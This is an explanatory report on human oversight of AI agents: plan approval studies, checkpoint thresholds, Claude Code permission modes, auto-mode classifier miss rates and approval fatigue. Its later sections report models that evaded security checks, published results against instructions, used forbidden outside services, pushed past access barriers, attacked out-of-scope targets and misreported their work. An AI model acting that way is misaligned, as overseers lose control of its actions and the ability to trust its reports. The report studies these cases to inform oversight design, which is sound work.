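| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 75% |
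| Flights | Sound | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% |

Editing had a statistically significant effect on only two tasks. It helped slightly on the currency exchange task and hurt on the alarm task, where the original plan was already correct. Participants who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in their plans.

A newer model would probably write plans with fewer flaws than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but the remaining flaws might be harder to see. People may also read plans less carefully as an agent improves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less involved as their confidence in an agent grows.

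### When the agent departs from the plan

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. In a study by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 attempts with a high-quality plan still ended in the wrong result. In almost half of those failures, the agent chose the right tool but gave it at least one wrong value. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action for some step.

In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A better plan couldn't have prevented this mistake, because the agent chose the itinerary after planning. When participants could correct the agent's actions during the run, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

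Agents can also ignore a person's changes. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. The prototype shows the user an editable plan and starts only after the user accepts it. If it needs a new plan during the run, it asks for approval again. Of 12 people who tried it, four said it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't included their changes.

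One remedy is to keep showing the agent the plan. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) do this because they don't rely on an agent to retain the original instructions. A harness can also insert the plan into the prompt at intervals, one of eight arrangements that *From Plan to Action* (2026) compares on software tasks. Repeating the plan may help an agent that has lost track of it, but it can't correct the agent's misunderstanding of a step.

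### What people add to a plan

People may be better at supplying information the agent lacks than at finding its mistakes. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. The plan is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells the charger can redirect the agent before it starts. Seven of the 12 participants in their study edited plans, usually to add preferences of this kind.

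Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much human help improves accuracy, with language models simulating the users. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from planning together, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks and could help when the agent got stuck. It had information that a real supervisor often wouldn't have, and it presumably read every plan in full, which a busy person might not do.

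### What planning costs in time

Kumar and colleagues compared an Excel agent with and without a planning mode. Each of the 24 participants did one task with each version, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In planning mode, the agent first asked questions, then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps.

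| Average per task | With planning mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Exchanges with the agent | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Exchanges spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens the agent generated (approx.) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Planning added about a minute and a half but reduced later corrections and the amount of text the agent generated. The finished spreadsheets were much the same, but participants preferred the planning mode on most measures. Fourteen spoke positively about being able to edit the plan, although only two edited it directly. Ten changed the first plan, counting those who did so through requests in the chat.

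Participants gave more of their requirements in answer to the agent's questions than in any other part of the process. They answered 88 of 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of their requirements. About 8% came from reading the plan. An operator who wants to settle ambiguities early might therefore get much of the benefit from a few good questions, without a formal plan.

The nine participants who described their requirements most fully at the start preferred to work without planning. All the tasks were short, and a mistake in a household budget is easy to fix, so the study can't show how useful planning is for long tasks. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

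In He and colleagues' study, participants who could both edit plans and correct actions also took longer. The researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the estimated half hour, or less than two extra minutes per task across six tasks.

### Reviewing the result instead

People often miss flaws in an agent's plan, and they also miss mistakes in its finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined what appears to be the same set of 12 Magentic-UI sessions. Participants could edit the plan, watch the browser, take control of it and read a final summary, yet 16 of 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. In one, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

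The researchers then tested three ways of summarizing a finished run, with another 12 people. Participants found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A neat sequence of steps can therefore increase unwarranted trust after a run as well as before it.

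In a third study, 12 participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small, but this result suggests that users' confidence may be a poor way to judge a display.

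*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone, and should supervise the agent while it works. But many users want to do something else in the meantime. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

### When approval beforehand is worth it

The two kinds of review can also support each other. Programmers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) report that code takes less effort to review when it follows their own specification. One recommends reading the plan before the agent uses many tokens on a vague request. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put effort into planning to avoid repairs later, but some find it hard to know in advance how much guidance an agent needs.

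These are impressions from experience. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on results an open question. It proposes comparing how quickly developers accept changes, and how often they later undo them, with and without a plan.

A rough calculation can show when approval is likely to pay off. If someone will review the result in any case, reading the plan first saves time when

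*pdL* > *r*

where *p* is the probability that the agent is about to take a wrong approach, *d* is the probability that the reader notices, *L* is the time lost if the run goes ahead and *r* is the time spent reading the plan. Suppose the plan takes two minutes to read, the agent is wrong 20% of the time and the reader notices half of those cases. Approval then saves time if a wrong run would waste more than 20 minutes. If the reader notices only one bad plan in ten, the threshold rises to 100 minutes.

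Approving a plan before every ten-line edit probably takes longer than rejecting the bad edits afterward. Reviewing a plan first could be worth the delay for a change to 60 files, even if the review has only a modest chance of catching a wrong approach.

### Why Cursor reviews finished edits

According to OpenAI, Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 tells the agent that it should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". Instead, the agent should make the changes and let the user accept or reject them.

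This works because Cursor displays the agent's edits as proposals, so a user who dislikes one can reject it and lose only some time and tokens. The user also judges actual code, which can reveal problems that a short plan wouldn't mention. But a user can't click "reject" to recall an email, reverse a payment or restore records the agent has deleted from a live database. If an agent can take such actions, *L* includes damage that no later review can repair, and someone should approve the action beforehand.

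The approach also requires results that people can review easily. At first, GPT-5's status messages interrupted Cursor's users, and its code was sometimes hard to read because it used single-letter variable names. Cursor shortened the messages and prompted the model to write clearer, less terse code. Users now get less commentary but can check the code more easily. But a user facing hundreds of changed lines may still accept them without reading them all. OpenAI gives no figures on how often users rejected edits or missed faults.

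Operators can create similar conditions in other products. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins in place of final actions. For example, an email agent could save its messages as drafts so that the user can review the finished text before it is sent. According to the paper, a log and a later check are enough for low-risk browsing, but high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval.

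### Losing the explanations at low effort

An operator who lowers effort to save money may unintentionally give supervisors less information about the agent's plan. Anthropic documents that Claude is less likely to explain its plan at lower effort, so a supervisor who relies on those explanations may miss a wrong approach.

The operator can ask for a plan and progress messages in the prompt. OpenAI says the prompt can also control how often GPT-5 writes them and how detailed they are. If a person has to approve the approach, a planning mode is safer because the harness can withhold the editing tools until the person approves. The operator should still read a few plans written at the lower effort setting, since a model using fewer tokens might write a plan too brief to reveal a mistake.

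## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

A planning mode gives a person one chance to object before the edits begin. After that, the agent may take hundreds of actions, and a budget does little to make them safe because it limits only how much the agent does. Reading 200 files could use up much of a token budget without changing anything, while deleting a file takes one short command that costs a fraction of a cent.

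Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's stored history). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Unlike a spending cap, a checkpoint could have helped here by making the agent pause for a person to review its work, answer a question or approve an action.

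### Consequence, uncertainty and elapsed work

An operator can base checkpoints on the consequences of an action, for example by requiring approval for every payment, deletion or message to an outsider, however confident the agent is. The harness can enforce this, but the type of action is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. The same delete command could remove a scratch file the agent made a minute ago or the only copy of someone's thesis.

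Uncertainty can also trigger a checkpoint. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user wanted a job deleted, but the agent was guessing which one. A simple rule about deletions applies whether or not the agent is sure, so the model usually has to recognize its own doubt and ask.

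A third kind of checkpoint comes after a set number of turns, hours or dollars, as when a Managed Agents session pauses at its spending cap. It gives a person a chance to notice that the agent has drifted from the request. But it also interrupts runs that are going well, and it comes too late if the agent does something harmful in the second turn.

In its GPT-5 guide, OpenAI bases the decision to ask on both the consequences of an action and the agent's uncertainty. In its example of a shopping agent, the payment and checkout tools have a low uncertainty threshold, so the agent should ask the user even when it has only a small doubt. The search tool has an extremely high threshold, so the agent should almost never ask before searching. A coding agent should ask much more readily before deleting a file than before searching for text. These thresholds would conflict with an operator's instruction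 never to hand control back to the user.

### A threshold for each action

The inequality for plan approval also applies to single actions, with *a*, the loss from asking, in place of the time spent reading the plan. The agent should ask when *p*, the probability that the action is wrong, is greater than *a*/(*dL*). As before, *d* is the probability that the person notices a mistake, and *L* is now the loss from a wrong action.

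In this example, each question costs 50 cents of the user's time, and the user notices 90% of mistakes. These numbers and the losses below are invented.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a product | 1 cent | Never worth asking |
| Order an item the user can return | $15 | 3.7% |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $200 | 0.28% |

Running a search that is certain to be wrong still costs less than asking a person about it. To buy the ticket without asking, the agent would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the purchase was right. Few agents can judge their own certainty that precisely, so it is simpler for operators to require approval for every non-refundable purchase.

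The delay from asking also depends on whether anyone is there to answer. If the user is asleep, one question might hold up the run for eight hours. The agent can reduce the delay by working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which determine what Claude Code can do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Intended use |
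|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that pass an automatic check | Exploring before any edits |
| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user has approved in advance | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines |

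The name "accept edits" is slightly misleading, because this mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder.

Users can add rules for particular tools. A deny rule blocks a tool in every mode, including bypass, and an ask rule always makes the harness request approval. An operator could put an ask rule on a payment tool and let searches run without approval.

According to Anthropic, the harness in the Agent SDK checks deny rules first, then the permission mode, then allow rules. If none of these determines whether an action is allowed, the harness calls a function written by the developer, which can pass the question to a person. In bypass mode the harness never calls that function, so developers can't rely on it for approvals.

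### How auto mode replaces the person

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews risky actions before they run. Reads and edits inside the project skip this review, partly because users can inspect the edits afterwards. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length only about the actions it flagged.

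Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to take over. If the run has no way to ask anyone, it ends.

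In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

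Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so someone who turns it on to avoid permission prompts may get fewer questions about what their request means. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks if the prompt explicitly relies on such questions, so users can request them there.

### What users do with the choice

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the run and intervening when something looks wrong. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their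 preferences.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A user who approves every action automatically can still get questions from the agent, because the agent can have permission to act without knowing what the user wants.

The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's estimate measures the difficulty of tasks in a test without real-world consequences,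 so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 could safely work alone on someone's computer for five hours.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions may stop reading the requests carefully, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The company first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

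Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by habit. About 62% of users have reduced the number of prompts they see by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Anthropic tested the effect more directly with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

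The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, so also asking people to approve every command would have added little protection in this test.

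Fatigue can make a question not worth asking, because tired users notice fewer mistakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent is about to buy the wrong $200 ticket. If the user notices 17% of mistakes, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.17 × 200 = 68 cents, which is more than the assumed 50-cent cost of the question. If the user notices only 5%, the expected saving falls to 20 cents, which is less than that cost. A prompt about a harmless search wastes a few seconds and may also make the user less careful with the next payment.

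### The case for fewer checkpoints

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Besides the experiment, it has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

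This comparison doesn't show that manual approval caused more harm, because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the people using it may have been doing riskier tasks.

Fewer prompts can also discourage people from turning off protection. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although heavier users may be more likely to adopt it.

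### The case for keeping some

An automatic check can miss actions that a careful person would stop. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

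Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable test, in which an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios involving software operations. Many of the risky changes went through file edits, which skip the classifier. The miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower because ambiguous cases are harder than everyday ones, but they are also the cases where asking the user would help most.

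OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test of having agents ask for approval more selectively. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must ask the user, such as before sending certain messages or making certain purchases. OpenAI tested several models with and without this policy on workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

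| Model | Harmful outcomes, no policy | With policy | Unauthorized transactions, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference for the GPT-5.6 models, especially in transactions. Even without the policy, Astra made far fewer mistakes than those models, so the policy had fewer to prevent. It didn't reduce Astra's rate of improper data disclosure, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

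A written policy also depends on the model recognizing when it applies. For actions that could do serious damage, an operator can have the harness require approval as well. Removing routine approval requests should make that approval more useful, because the user will have fewer requests to read. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When persistence runs past permission

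A persistent agent tries to overcome obstacles, but some obstacles are deliberate. A failing test is usually a problem for the agent to solve, while a refused login may mean that someone has decided the agent shouldn't have access. Both appear as error messages, so the agent has to work out whether an obstacle is deliberate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one incident, it got around restrictions and published results on a public site, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it.

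Conflicting instructions contributed to the first incident. The benchmark's rules called for participants to publish their results, and the agent followed those rules over OpenAI's narrower instruction. In the second incident, the agent acknowledged in its comments to the user that it was evading the check, so it knew the check existed.

OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that approving single actions isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would never approve. The company added a monitor that reviews the run in progress and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better.

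OpenAI repeated some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged all the missed actions low in severity and restored limited access. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Someone also has to respond to a monitor's warnings. In September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline used a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

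### Silence isn't permission

OpenAI says most of the unwanted behaviour it sees in coding agents happens because they are too eager to finish the task and assume they may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. In one test, agents met barriers such as a refused request for access. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra.

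Stating an agent's limits explicitly can make it less likely to exceed them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it isn't clear how well these rates would apply to real systems.

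Astra often asked for permission in these tests, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An unattended agent shouldn't be able to treat such a message as approval. If nobody is available to answer, the harness should refuse the action or end the run.

### Finishing the job or staying within scope

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done.

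Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). An agent that stops at every obstacle leaves work unfinished, but training it to persist may also lead it to bypass restrictions. Finishing the work and respecting restrictions don't always conflict, though. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and respected restrictions more often in OpenAI's tests.

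It isn't clear whether raising the effort setting makes an agent more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI reports its results for the test with barriers at maximum effort and gives no rates for lower levels. In the closest evidence, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the original developers' fix far more often at `xhigh` than at low effort, but taking a shortcut to an answer isn't the same as ignoring a restriction. Higher effort might give an agent more chances to find a way around a restriction, or help it recognize that it should stop.
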